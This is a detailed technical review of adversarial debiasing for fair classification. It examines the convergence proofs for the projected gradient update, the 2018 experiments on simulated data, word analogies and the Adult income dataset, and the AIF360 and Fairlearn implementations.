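Proposition 1 assumes that the adversary's loss L_A is concave in the predictor's weights W, but L_A is convex in W when both models are logistic regressions. In that case, the log-odds of the predictor's score are a weighted sum W·x of the features, and an adversary that predicts a person's sex has log-odds v(W·x) + b. For a fixed adversary, these log-odds are linear in W, and L_A is convex because cross-entropy is a convex function of the log-odds.

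Step 2 of the proof then fails, because a point with zero gradient is a minimum of a convex function. If h is zero while the adversary still uses the score, the predictor's weights are the ones that help this adversary most, and the score reveals sex as well as any logistic regression on the features could. Such a point is unstable, because the term −αh pushes the predictor away from it after the slightest disturbance. But the loss has no maximum either, because the predictor can raise it without limit by making misleading scores more extreme, unless the adversary ignores the score. Training may still end with an adversary that ignores the score, but Proposition 1 does not prove that it will.

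### Where the update comes to rest

Even with the right curvature, convergence is an assumption, and the update rule makes it a demanding one. The bracket in the update, u = g − proj_h(g) − αh, consists of a part at right angles to h and a part along it. By Pythagoras,

|u|² = |g − proj_h(g)|² + α²|h|².

If α is above zero, u can be zero only if h is zero. The projection term is then zero by definition, so u = g, and g must be zero too. The predictor's weights therefore stop changing only where the prediction loss and the adversary's loss both have zero gradient with respect to those weights.

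For a logistic regression, the gradient of the prediction loss is zero only at the minimum, which is the undebiased model. If fairness reduces accuracy, the update is not zero at the fair solution, so training can only approach it. As it does, g tends to a nonzero vector. For u to shrink to zero, h must keep shrinking and line up with g, so that the projection removes nearly all of g.

A small invented game shows this happening. Let the predictor's weight w₁ measure how strongly the score depends on sex, and let w₂ stand for everything else. Set

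L_P = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)² and L_A = ½v² − vw₁,

where v is the adversary's only weight and L_A is measured relative to its baseline. Accuracy is best at w₁ = w₂ = 1. The adversary's best reply is v = w₁, so it gains from the score unless w₁ is zero, and the best fair predictor has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. L_A is convex in v and linear in the predictor's weights, which counts as concave, so the game meets Proposition 1's conditions on the loss.

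Here g = (w₁ − 1, w₂ − 1) and h = (−v, 0). As long as v is not zero, the projection sets the first entry of g to zero, and the step changes w₁ by −ηαv. With small steps, w₁ and v tend to zero for any positive α and w₂ tends to 1, so the projected update finds the best fair predictor.

Without the projection, gradient reversal settles where 1 − w₁ = αw₁, so w₁ = 1/(1 + α). This is 0.8 for α = 0.25 and 0.1 for α = 9. A fixed weight therefore gives a compromise between accuracy and independence, and only an infinite weight would remove the dependence entirely. The projection avoids this compromise because its adaptive weight grows as h shrinks. This is a stronger argument for the projection than the one in the 2018 paper, which is about single steps that help the adversary.

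### The jump at zero

The same mechanism makes the rule fragile near its goal, where h is close to zero. The projection depends only on the direction of h, so it removes the same component of g whether h has length 1 or 0.000001, but it removes nothing when h is exactly zero.

In the game, suppose training reaches the fair solution exactly, with w₁ = 0 and v = 0. Then h = 0, so the update is plain gradient descent and raises w₁ to η. The score depends on sex again, and the projection can't resume until the adversary relearns that dependence.

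Exact zeros are rare, but batch noise has a similar effect once it outweighs h, because the projection then lets through much of the component it should remove. If the noise in the game has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each entry of h, then with α = 0.25 and small steps, w₁ settles at about 0.3 on average instead of zero. This is still much better than the 0.8 under gradient reversal, but the guarantee of full independence no longer holds. A larger α or larger batches bring w₁ closer to zero.

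### Published convergence results

*Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (Celis and Keswani, 2019) contains the only published convergence analysis of the projected update. It notes that the 2018 paper gave no convergence guarantee, and it bounds the number of steps needed to bring a fairness objective, L_F, within ε of its best value. If α shrinks as 1/t^c at step t, with c below ½, the bound grows as (1/ε)^(1/(1−2c)), or 1/ε² for c = ¼.

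Their assumptions remove most of the problem's difficulty. L_F is concave in all the weights together, and the updates to both the predictor and the adversary aim to increase it, so the two do not compete over L_F. The theorem also requires the lengths of g and of the gradient of L_F to stay within a constant factor of each other. Wherever one is zero, the other must be zero too, so the fair solution loses no accuracy. The invented game violates this condition at its fair solution. The theorem also does not cover the settings used in either paper. Zhang and colleagues let α grow as √t, and the algorithm of Celis and Keswani uses α = 1/√t, which is just outside the permitted range. Their bounds for an accelerated version of the algorithm contain terms that do not shrink with longer training.

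Research on constrained optimization offers a closer match. *Orthogonal Directions Constrained Gradient Method* (Schechtman, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for minimizing a function when the solution must satisfy a set of equations. One version removes from the function's gradient its component along the gradient of the squared violation of those equations, then adds a step that reduces the violation. This update is the 2018 rule with a fixed measure of unfairness in place of the adversary.

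It has the same jump, because the gradient of a squared violation is zero wherever the violation is zero. If the method starts at a point that satisfies the equations, it provably gets within ε of its target in about 1/ε³ steps, compared with 1/ε² for the full method. However, it is no longer guaranteed to converge to the set of permitted solutions. The noisy version allows errors in the function's gradient but not in the direction of projection, where the 2018 rule is most vulnerable to errors.

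Their full method avoids the jump by projecting against the gradients of the equations themselves, which are not zero at a solution. A similar method for debiasing would project against the gradient of a signed quantity, such as the difference between women's and men's average scores. In the game, this direction is always (1, 0), even when w₁ is zero. However, someone would have to choose the quantity in advance, which the adversary was supposed to make unnecessary.

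In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) study adversarial training without the projection. They treat gradient reversal as a game between three networks and warn that it can cycle forever. Near a suitable equilibrium, plain gradient descent is guaranteed to converge only if the step size is below a limit. Acuna and colleagues remove this limit by replacing gradient descent with more accurate methods for solving a differential equation. The invented game also has a step-size limit under the projected update. If both players use the same step size η and α is above ¼, the weights spiral inwards only when η is smaller than 1/α. A larger α, which pushes harder against the adversary, therefore requires smaller steps.

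*Quasi-Newton Methods for Saddle Point Problems and Beyond* (2021) tests its algorithms on the logistic predictor and logistic adversary discussed above, without the projection. These algorithms must start near a solution, so another method has to run first. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, show that when an adversary takes a learned representation as input, the problem is neither convex nor differentiable even if every model in it is linear, so the difficulty does not come from neural networks. They solve the linear case exactly with matrix algebra, whereas simultaneous gradient steps have no guarantee. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) combines the two approaches by keeping a deep network for the representation and computing the best simple adversary exactly at each step, which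 removes the cycling because the adversary is always optimal for the current representation.

Fairness methods can have convergence proofs that don't require the objective to be concave in the predictor's weights. In *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021) replace the adversary with a small matrix of weights whose objective is a concave quadratic. They prove that their algorithm converges to an approximate solution for any batch size, even a single person. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) proves that a related method reaches a nearly stationary point in about 1/ε² steps. At such a point the slopes are almost zero, but a better model may exist elsewhere.

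Lowy and colleagues list the 2018 method among those without a guarantee, and explain that there is no straightforward way to get an unbiased estimate of the gradient of its fairness measure. Part of the problem with the published rule is the projection, because batch noise distorts it in a way that does not average out.

### Outside the theorems

The propositions describe a whole population, but training uses only a sample. Xu and colleagues bound the error in usable information measured on a sample, but the bound is loose for a sample the size of the Adult test set. If the adversary's probabilities can fall as low as 10%, it allows an error of at least 0.088, with 90% confidence. The undebiased model's gap of 17 percentage points in selection rates corresponds to only 0.023 of usable information. The same sample gives a much more precise estimate of the gap itself, with a standard error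 of about 0.6 percentage points.

Independence is also specific to the population the model was trained on. If a bank trains a model on applicants from one region and uses it in another, where jobs, ages and family circumstances differ between the sexes in other ways, the scores can depend on sex. The guarantee also does not cover attributes that the adversary was not trained to predict. Scores can be independent of sex and of race separately, yet still be distributed differently for black women than for everyone else, unless the adversary predicts the combination of sex and race.

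The theorems cover only the predictor's score, not its inner layers, which researchers have tested for leaked information about the protected attribute. A loan officer who combines a fair score with other facts about the applicant can also make the final decision depend on that attribute again.

The proofs do not guarantee accuracy. Zhang and colleagues expect the predictor to perform well because it also reduces its prediction loss, but that loss does not appear in any of the three propositions. A predictor that gives everyone the same score satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, because even the best adversary then performs exactly at its baseline.

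## What did the original experiments show?

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, word analogies and the Adult dataset. In each case, training reduced the bias it was meant to reduce. However, none of the experiments compares the update rule with and without the projection term, so they don't show what the projection adds.

### Simulated data

The simulated data has a known structure, so readers can check the result by hand. For each person, a coin toss sets the sensitive attribute r to 0 or 1. The program then draws a hidden quantity v from a normal distribution with mean r and variance 1, and two noisy copies of it, u and w, each with mean v and variance 1. The true label is 1 if w is above zero. The predictor receives r and u but not v or w. One could think of v as skill, u as a test result and w as later performance at work.

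An ordinary logistic regression learns roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ turns log-odds into a probability. This is close to the best possible model. Without the test result, the best estimate of v is r, with variance 1. The test result u is an equally reliable estimate, so the best combined estimate is the average, (u + r)/2, with variance ½. Since w adds noise of variance 1, it has that same mean and a variance of 1.5. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that w is above zero is

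Φ((u + r) / (2√1.5)) ≈ Φ(0.41u + 0.41r).

Φ(x) is close to σ(1.7x), which gives σ(0.69u + 0.69r).

With a threshold of 0.5, this model selects everyone for whom u + r is positive, which is 50% of the group with r = 0 and 92% of the group with r = 1. The true rates are 50% and 76%, so the ordinary model widens the gap between the groups.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the predictor for demographic parity, against a second logistic model that predicts r from the score. The result was roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The weights on u and r are equal and opposite because u has mean r and variance 2 within each group, so u − r has mean 0 and variance 2 in both. With any other weights, the weighted sum would have a different mean in each group, which would violate demographic parity.

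A fair logistic regression can therefore use only u − r. Given only this difference, w has mean ½ + (u − r)/2 and variance 1.75, of which ¼ comes from uncertainty about r. Treating w as normal gives the model σ(0.64u − 0.64r + 0.64), so the trained model is close to the most accurate fair model of this form. The trained model selects 76% of each group.

The debiased model still uses the sensitive attribute, but with a negative weight. For two people with the same test result, u = 1, the ordinary model gives 0.67 to the person with r = 0 and 0.80 to the person with r = 1. The debiased model gives them 0.77 and 0.65, respectively. A result of 1 is above average in the r = 0 group and average in the r = 1 group, and the debiased model in effect scores people relative to their own group.

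Deleting r from the inputs would have made this impossible. Because u is higher on average in one group, a logistic regression with u as its only input can reach demographic parity only by giving u no weight, which would give everyone the same score.

### Word analogies

Programs can solve some analogies by arithmetic on word embeddings. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", the program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and looks for the nearest word, which is usually "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic produces stereotypes such as the one in its title.

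They also found a direction in the embedding that captures much of what distinguishes male from female words. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and computed the principal components of the differences. The first component explained most of the variation. Zhang and colleagues used this method to find a gender direction, written d here to avoid confusion with the gradient g.

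Their predictor takes the vectors of the first three words in an analogy and computes v, the usual sum and difference. It then outputs

ŷ = v − w(w·v),

where w is a vector of learned weights (v and w are unrelated to the variables in the simulated data). If w has length 1, this removes the component of v along w, and if w is zero, it leaves v unchanged. This projection of word vectors is part of the predictor, unlike the projection of gradients, which changes how training updates w. The adversary uses a weighted sum of the entries of ŷ to predict how far the correct answer lies along d.

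Zhang and colleagues trained the predictor on a standard set of analogies, using embeddings from Wikipedia. Without debiasing, w had length 0.82 and a dot product with d of 0.08. With debiasing, its length was 0.96 and the dot product was 0.55, so the angle between w and d shrank from about 84 to 55 degrees. Zhang and colleagues had expected w to end up close to d and consider this confirmed, although 55 degrees is still a wide angle.

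The angle may not matter much, because the best way to defeat a linear adversary is to remove the direction in which v correlates with the adversary's target, which may not be d. The length of w is a bigger problem. At 0.96, the predictor shrinks the component along w to about 8% of its original size instead of removing it. An adversary could undo this by multiplying the component by 13, so the best linear adversary can predict gender as well from ŷ as from v. Preventing this requires w to have a length of exactly 1.

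Zhang and colleagues use the analogy "he is to she as doctor is to what?" to show how debiasing changes which words are nearest to the predicted answer. Without debiasing, the nine nearest words include "nurse", "nanny", "maid", "mother" and "woman". With debiasing, they are "nurse", "obstetrician", "pediatrician", "dentist", "surgeon", "physician", "cardiologist", "pharmacist" and "hospital". "Nurse" comes first in both lists. Zhang and colleagues explain that it is the nearest neighbor of "doctor" in this embedding, so no amount of debiasing would change that.

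"Doctor" appears in neither list, probably because analogy programs usually exclude the words in the question from the answers. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, tested the effect of this rule on an embedding trained on Google News. The same question produced "nurse" with the rule and "doctor" without it. "Nurse" in first place is therefore weak evidence of bias, before or after debiasing. Nissim and colleagues also point out that such questions are ambiguous. Words like "obstetrician", second in the debiased list, may reflect the patients' sex rather than the doctor's.

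The other words in the list shifted from women's roles to medical jobs, but this is a single example. Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated 150 analogies from their original embedding and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. For 29 of the analogies, at least half of the workers saw a stereotype. Zhang and colleagues report no such count. They also do not measure how many ordinary analogies the debiased predictor still solves, though they mention that it still solves "man is to woman as he is to she".

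In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg argue that removing a gender direction mostly hides the bias. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the embedding of Bolukbasi and colleagues and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. Words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" are no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but they remain close to each other. Gonen and Goldberg expected similar results for the method of Zhang and colleagues but did not test that method. Their expectation is reasonable because the 2018 predictor changes vectors along only one direction, which leaves most distances between words almost intact.

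Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, ran the clustering test on an adapted version of the adversarial method. Clustering accuracy fell from 99.4% to 66%. Removing the gender direction instead gave 88.9%, and chance would give 50%. But the adapted version retrains every word vector, so it can change the embedding far more than the 2018 predictor. Kenna also trained it on one short book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with only 1,312 distinct words, and did not test whether the debiased vectors were still useful.

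### The income classifier and its adversary

Of the three experiments, only the one on the Adult dataset reports error rates on people outside the training data. The predictor is a logistic regression, and the goal is equalized odds between women and men. The paper lists sex among the input features, so the debiased model could give sex a weight that offsets the features correlated with it, as in the simulated data. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the weights that would show whether it did.

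The adversary, described above, sharpens the predictor's score with the formula

s = σ((1 + |c|) × log-odds of Ŷ),

where c is a learned number. The 1 keeps the factor from reaching zero, where the adversary would ignore the score and might get stuck. Its estimate of a person's sex then depends on s, sy and s(1 − y).

The first of these terms is redundant because it is the sum of the other two. If s is 0 or 1, the adversary can make only three predictions: one for everyone the predictor rejects, one for the high earners it selects and one for the low earners it selects. The lack of a separate constant for each label, noted above as a weakness, also changes what the adversary enforces. The adversary gains nothing from the score only if women make up the same share of all three groups. Women and men then have equal selection rates, which is demographic parity.

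Under equalized odds, women would make up about 15% of the selected high earners and 39% of the selected low earners, matching their shares of all high and low earners in the test set. This adversary could use that difference, so it would keep pushing the predictor away from equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues report that their models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds at first. They mention local minima and say that increasing α during training helped, but the form of the adversary may also partly explain the result.

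Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's final model came close to equalized odds. However, the best adversary's loss of 0.623, calculated above, is lower than the 0.636 of an adversary that ignores the score. The score still helped the adversary predict the protected attribute, so Proposition 1 does not explain why training ended where it did.

### Results on the Adult dataset

The table combines the published counts for one model trained without debiasing ("before") and one trained with it ("after"). The percentages are calculated from these counts.

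| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners selected | 325 of 590 | 327 of 590 | 2,062 of 3,256 | 1,840 of 3,256 |
| Low earners selected | 120 of 4,831 | 313 of 4,831 | 697 of 7,604 | 533 of 7,604 |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Selection rate | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
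| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

Debiasing reduced the gap in false positive rates from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.2 points to 1.1. It also lowered overall accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. A model that rejected everyone would be right 76.4% of the time, so debiasing removed about a sixth of the ordinary model's advantage over that baseline.

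Selection rates still differ by 10 percentage points, and women's rate is 54% of men's, so the model is far from demographic parity. This is not a failure of the method, because equalized odds implies different selection rates when a larger share of men than women have high incomes.

After debiasing, the false negative rates became similar mostly because the model correctly identified 222 fewer high-earning men. It identified only two more high-earning women. The false positive rate rose for women and fell for men, as the model wrongly classified 193 more low-earning women and 164 fewer low-earning men as high earners.

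Most of the lost accuracy comes from predictions about women. The debiased model makes 249 more mistakes than the ordinary one, and 191 of these are about women, who make up a third of the test set. Among women the model predicted to be high earners, the share who actually were fell from 73% before debiasing to 51% after. For men, it rose from 75% to 78%.

Debiasing seems to have made the scores worse at telling high-earning women from low-earning ones, as well as raising women's scores overall. The debiased model selects 195 more women than the ordinary model, but the net gain in high earners is only two. Picking 195 women at random from those the ordinary model rejected would have added about ten, because 5.3% of the rejected women were high earners. Merely lowering the threshold for women would probably also have added more than two.

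### The comparison with Beutel and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues also compare their error rates with those of the earlier adversarial method of Beutel and colleagues. They conclude that their method equalizes the groups better but that the earlier one has lower false negative rates. However, the figures for the earlier method seem to treat low income as the positive class.

For the earlier method without debiasing, the row gives false positive rates of 18.8% for women and 12.0% for men, and false negative rates of 6.5% for women and 18.3% for men. If high earners are the positive class, the model wrongly classifies low-earning women as high earners more often than it does low-earning men, which is the opposite of the usual pattern on this dataset. If low earners are the positive class, the model misses a larger share of high-earning women and wrongly classifies a larger share of low-earning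 men as high earners, as Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression does.

Beutel and colleagues report the gaps in error rates between the sexes, but not the rates themselves. For their model without an adversary, the gap is 10.8 points among low earners and 5.9 among high earners. The gaps in the 2018 table are 6.8 and 11.8 points as printed, or 11.8 and 6.8 with the classes swapped. The swapped version also gives a more plausible difference in selection rates. Given the mix of incomes in the 2018 test set, the difference would be about 25 points with the classes swapped and 6 as printed, while Beutel and colleagues report 19. Neither version matches exactly, so the figures may come from a different run.

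Even if the row were corrected, the comparison would still be unfair. Beutel and colleagues used a neural network with a hidden layer, applied the adversary to that layer and tested on 8,140 people instead of 16,281. They also set the threshold so that the share of people selected matched the share of high earners in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' debiased model selects 18.5% of people, although 23.6% are high earners. Selecting fewer people by itself raises the model's false negative rates and lowers its false positive rates. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the projection, the adversary's input or something else made the difference.

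### How much the Adult result proves

Zhang and colleagues write that the model achieves equalized odds to within 1%, which is a slight overstatement because the gap in false negative rates is 1.1 points. In a summary on Google's research site, they go further and describe a model that "maintains accuracy while ensuring equality of odds".

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell support the claim of near equality with significance tests, which give p-values of 0.25 for the gap in false positive rates and 0.62 for false negative rates. A high p-value means that the data is compatible with equal rates, but substantial differences may also be compatible with it. A confidence interval shows how large these could be. For the women's rate minus the men's, the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +0.4 percentage points for false positives and from −3.3 to +5.4 points for false negatives. The model could therefore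 miss high-earning women over five points more often than high-earning men, which is about two thirds of the gap before debiasing. The second interval is wide because the test set contains only 590 high-earning women.

These intervals account for the random choice of test people but not for randomness in training. Zhang and colleagues trained one model with debiasing and one without, while Beutel and colleagues averaged ten runs for each setting. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on newer census data 50 times per setting, changing only the random starting weights, the order of the training data, or both. Overall performance hardly changed between runs, but the gap in error rates between women and men varied widely, mostly because of the data order. The variation persisted with three bias-reduction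 methods, which did not include adversarial debiasing.

Ganesh and colleagues trace this instability to the underrepresented group, whose predictions change more easily with the latest training batches. A logistic regression is normally more stable than a neural network, but training it against an adversary removes some of that stability. Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy". Beutel and colleagues found that their results varied much less between runs when the adversary trained on equal numbers of women and men. Zhang and colleagues do not mention balancing the data this way. They also do not mention a separate validation set, so they may have chosen their settings after seeing the test results, which would make the reported gaps smaller than those on new data.

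The dataset also limits the result. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the dataset from census records and found that the $50,000 cut-off is at the 76th percentile of income for the whole population but the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting an income below the cut-off, which explains why the ordinary logistic regression is more accurate for women than for men.

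Ding and colleagues then moved the income cut-off and applied three other fairness methods, one before training, one during and one after. Enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy considerably more when the cut-off was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. They did not test adversarial debiasing, but its small accuracy loss of 1.5 points may also depend on the cut-off.

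## How is it trained, and do the software libraries run the published algorithm?

The near-equal error rates on the Adult dataset depended on a training schedule as well as on the update rule. The two best-known open-source implementations, in the libraries AIF360 and Fairlearn, do not use that schedule by default. AIF360 also applies the projection separately to each part of the network, rather than once to the whole gradient as in the 2018 formula.

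### The published schedule

To get out of the local minima described above, Zhang and colleagues set the adversary weight to α = √t at step t and made the predictor's step size η proportional to 1/t. The step against the adversary has size αη, which shrinks as 1/√t even though α grows.

With this schedule, the predictor in effect learns the task first and fairness later. If η = 1/t, then over 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent, the step sizes on the prediction gradient g add up to about 10, and those on the adversary's gradient h to about 200. The first sum reaches half its total after 75 steps, and the second after about 2,500.

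The falling step size also helps stability. In the invented game above, the weights settle only if αη is below 1. If α grew while the step size stayed constant, αη would eventually cross that limit, but the published schedule makes αη shrink. Small steps can be mistaken for convergence, though. Between steps 10,000 and 20,000, the step sizes on g add up to only 0.7, so the predictor may barely move even if its update is far from zero.

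These calculations apply to plain gradient descent, but Zhang and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's update to roughly η or less. With Adam, a larger α mainly turns the step towards the direction that increases the adversary's loss, without making the step much longer.

### How training fails

Two baselines help in interpreting the loss curves. On the Adult test set, a predictor that gives everyone the same score has a prediction loss L_P of at least 0.547, and an adversary that ignores the score has a loss L_A of at least 0.636.

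Fairlearn's guide uses the term "mode collapse" for a failure in which the predictor learns to give everyone the same answer. Both losses are then near their baselines, and the fairness gap is close to zero, so a user who looks only at the gap will think that training has succeeded. The overall selection rate reveals the problem because it is near 0% or 100%, and accuracy is no better than always choosing the more common class.

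When training diverges, L_A climbs well above its baseline and stays there, usually with a rising L_P and scores close to 0 or 1. The predictor is exploiting the current adversary's mistakes faster than the adversary can correct them. The documentation of AllenNLP's *adversarial_bias_mitigator*, an implementation for text models, recommends smaller steps for both models and small initial weights for the adversary, so that the predictor does not adapt to a poor adversary. It also recommends raising the adversary's learning rate if the predictor hides the attribute too well.

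An adversary that is too weak or too slow is harder to spot. L_A stays near its baseline, as it would in a fair model, but the groups still have different selection rates. The loss curve is a poor guide because even a large gap in selection rates barely lowers the loss. The loss on a random batch of 128 people also varies by about 0.03 by chance. A better test is to freeze the predictor and train a new adversary on its scores for longer. If the new adversary reaches a clearly lower loss, the old one was too weak or too slow.

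An adversary can also be too strong. When it is confident and right about almost everyone, small changes in the score hardly affect its loss, so h is close to zero. The projection still works, but the push −αh becomes weak. An L_A far below its baseline together with a very short h indicates this problem. It is mainly a risk for adversaries attached to a hidden layer, which may identify people's sex almost perfectly, since a single income score rarely reveals that much.

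### The AIF360 code

AIF360 is a fairness toolkit that IBM first released in 2018. In version 0.2.3, the predictor is a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units, not a logistic regression. The adversary has the same form as in the 2018 experiment. By default, the program makes 50 passes through the data in batches of 128.

For each batch, the code computes g and h and then works through the predictor's weights one tensor at a time. A tensor is an array of weights, and this network has four: the weights from the features to the hidden units, the hidden units' biases, the weights from the hidden units to the output, and the output's bias. With g_k and h_k for the parts of g and h that belong to tensor k, the code

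1. divides h_k by its length;
2. subtracts from g_k its component along h_k;
3. subtracts αh_k, with α = 0.1 by default;
4. passes the result to Adam.

The last step means that Adam can undo part of the projection, as in the example with two weights above.

Projecting each tensor separately keeps the first-order result. The update for tensor k is

u_k = g_k − (g_k·h_k / |h_k|²) h_k − αh_k,

so h_k·u_k = −α|h_k|². Adding up the tensors gives h·u = −α|h|², exactly as for the whole gradient, and a small step of plain gradient descent raises L_A by the same ηα|h|².

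The cost to the predictor is higher, or at best equal. The squared length of what the code removes from g is the left side below, and the right side is what the published rule would remove:

Σ (g_k·h_k)² / |h_k|² ≥ (Σ g_k·h_k)² / Σ |h_k|².

This is a form of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal only if the ratio g_k·h_k / |h_k|² is the same for every tensor. Suppose two tensors contain one weight each, with g = (1, −1) and h = (1, 1). The whole gradients are at right angles, so the published rule removes nothing, but the AIF360 code projects tensor by tensor and removes all of g, because any number is a multiple of any nonzero number.

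That extreme case occurs in the library's own network. The output bias, which raises or lowers everyone's score together, is a tensor with one entry. Unless its part of h is exactly zero, the projection removes its whole prediction gradient and leaves only −αh_k, so the bias moves only to increase the adversary's loss. Because Adam's rescaling cancels constant factors, the bias moves at nearly the same speed whether α is 0.1 or 10.

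The damage is probably limited, because the other three tensors can also shift everyone's score. The largest has about 20,000 weights if the data has 100 feature columns, and removing one direction out of so many usually has little effect.

### What AIF360 aims for

The adversary in version 0.2.3 always receives the true label, so the code is designed for equalized odds. The program Orange Data Mining uses the library, but its guide, *fairness, adversarial debiasing*, names disparate impact and statistical parity difference as the focus. These are the ratio and the difference of the groups' selection rates. The guide misdescribes the design but may be partly right about the behavior, since this form of adversary tends to push towards equal selection rates.

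Several other details could mislead a user of that version:

- The adversary weight stays constant. Under the published schedule, α would reach about 113 by the end of 50 passes through the Adult training data, over a thousand times the default.
- The learning rate falls by 4% after every 1,000 counts of a step counter. With debiasing on, both models advance the counter, so the rate falls twice as fast as with debiasing off. A comparison between the two settings therefore changes more than the debiasing.
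- The class accepts only one protected group. If a user defines that group by two attributes, such as sex and race, the code silently uses the first and ignores the second.
- The seed controls the random choice of batches but not the network's starting weights, so two runs with the same seed can give different models.

A newer, scikit-learn-compatible AIF360 class removes some of these limits. According to its documentation, it accepts several sensitive attributes and considers every combination of their values. Its random seed also covers the starting weights, and unlike the older class, it returns scores as well as decisions. Setting the adversary weight to "None" turns on α = √t and a step size that falls roughly as 1/t. The default weight is still a constant 0.1, so most users will probably never run the published schedule.

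The original class is also still in use. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, lists adversarial debiasing in AIF360 version 0.6.1 as a method for binary classification. Its summary describes the adversary as guessing the attribute "from the predictions" and does not mention the true label, so the method sounds like one for demographic parity.

Wrappers can add errors. The R function in AIF360's *inprocessing adversarial debiasing* (2020) accepts an adversary weight, a seed, a number of training passes and a switch for turning debiasing off, but doesn't forward them to the Python code. A user who turns debiasing off still gets a debiased model, and after comparing it with a model trained with debiasing on, may conclude that debiasing has no effect.

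### Fairlearn's options

Fairlearn lets the user choose between demographic parity (the default) and equalized odds. It has no setting for equal opportunity. The current Fairlearn reference gives defaults of α = 1, a learning rate of 0.001 and a single pass through the data. Users can supply their own networks for both models. A function that runs after every batch can change α or stop training.

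| | 2018 Adult experiment | AIF360 0.2.3 | AIF360, newer class | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Logistic regression | One hidden layer | One hidden layer | User's choice |
| Fairness definition | Equalized odds | Equalized odds | No option listed | Demographic parity or equalized odds |
| Adversary weight α | √t | 0.1 by default | 0.1 by default, √t on request | 1 by default, or the user's own schedule |
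| Sensitive attribute | Sex | One, with two values | One or more, with combinations | One with two or more categories, or one or more numbers |

The library infers the losses for the label and the sensitive attribute from their data types, using cross-entropy for categories and squared error for decimal numbers. It treats ages stored as whole numbers as categories, one for each age, but treats the same ages stored as decimals as a quantity. With decimals, the adversary estimates the average age at each score. Even if it learns nothing from the score, the spread of ages could still differ between people with high and low scores.

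Fairlearn's guide gives the published formula for the update, which projects the whole gradient. The formula does not specify how to multiply two weight matrices in code, and this is easy to get wrong. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, but PyTorch's "inner" function takes the dot product of every row of one matrix with every row of the other. If one matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the correct answer is 0, but the entries of that function's output add up to 2.

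Users can test any implementation on one batch by checking that the update u, before the optimizer rescales it, satisfies h·u = −α|h|². If the equation also holds for each tensor separately, the code almost certainly projects tensor by tensor.

The library's public record includes at least one bug in its implementation of this method. In *MNT Fix bug*, SeanMcCarren corrected an error, unrelated to the projection, that gave some numerical data the wrong output shape. SeanMcCarren also describes the implementation there as big, highly parametrized and "not fully covered", apparently meaning by tests.

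### Fairlearn's Adult example

Fairlearn's *Basics & Model Specification of AdversarialFairness* trains a model for demographic parity on the Adult data with mostly default settings. It reports selection rates of 0.98 for women and 0.48 for men. These are the rates at which the model predicts low income, because the example uses the first person's label as the positive class, and that label is low income. The 91% accuracy for women confirms this, since a model that predicted high income for 98% of women would be wrong about most of them.

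The model therefore classifies 2% of women and 52% of men as high earners. That gap of 49 percentage points is almost three times the gap of the 2018 paper's ordinary logistic regression, which was trained without debiasing. The debiased model is thus much less fair by its own measure. It trained for only about 150 updates, which is probably too few. The example describes its accuracy as quite good, but a model that always predicted "low income" would be correct for 89% of women and 70% of men, nearly as often as this one.

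A second example tunes the training by setting α to 0.3√t, multiplying both models' learning rates by 0.995 after each batch, and stopping early if the results are good enough. In the older version, the selection rates are 0.74 for women and 0.87 for men, again for low income. So the model classifies 26% of women and 13% of men as high earners, which reverses the usual gap without closing it. This version also measures progress on the test set, so the test results can influence when training stops.

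The learning rate falls below 1% of its starting value within the first 1,000 of about 3,000 planned updates. After that, neither model changes much, and raising α further has little effect.

In a newer run, Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* reports 0.93 for women and 0.90 for men, which means that the model classifies 7% of women and 10% of men as high earners. The gap is down to 3.3 percentage points. But the model classifies only 9% of people as high earners, when about 24% are, and a low selection rate by itself keeps the gap small. Women's rate is 67% of men's, below the legal benchmark of 80%. Accuracy is 80.6%, compared with about 76% for always answering "low income".

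Both versions use the same random seed and nearly the same settings, so their different results show how sensitive the method is to software details. In both, the predictor ends in a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, although the guide says the last layer must not have one. If the library then applied its own sigmoid, as the guide describes, every predicted probability would be between 0.50 and 0.73.

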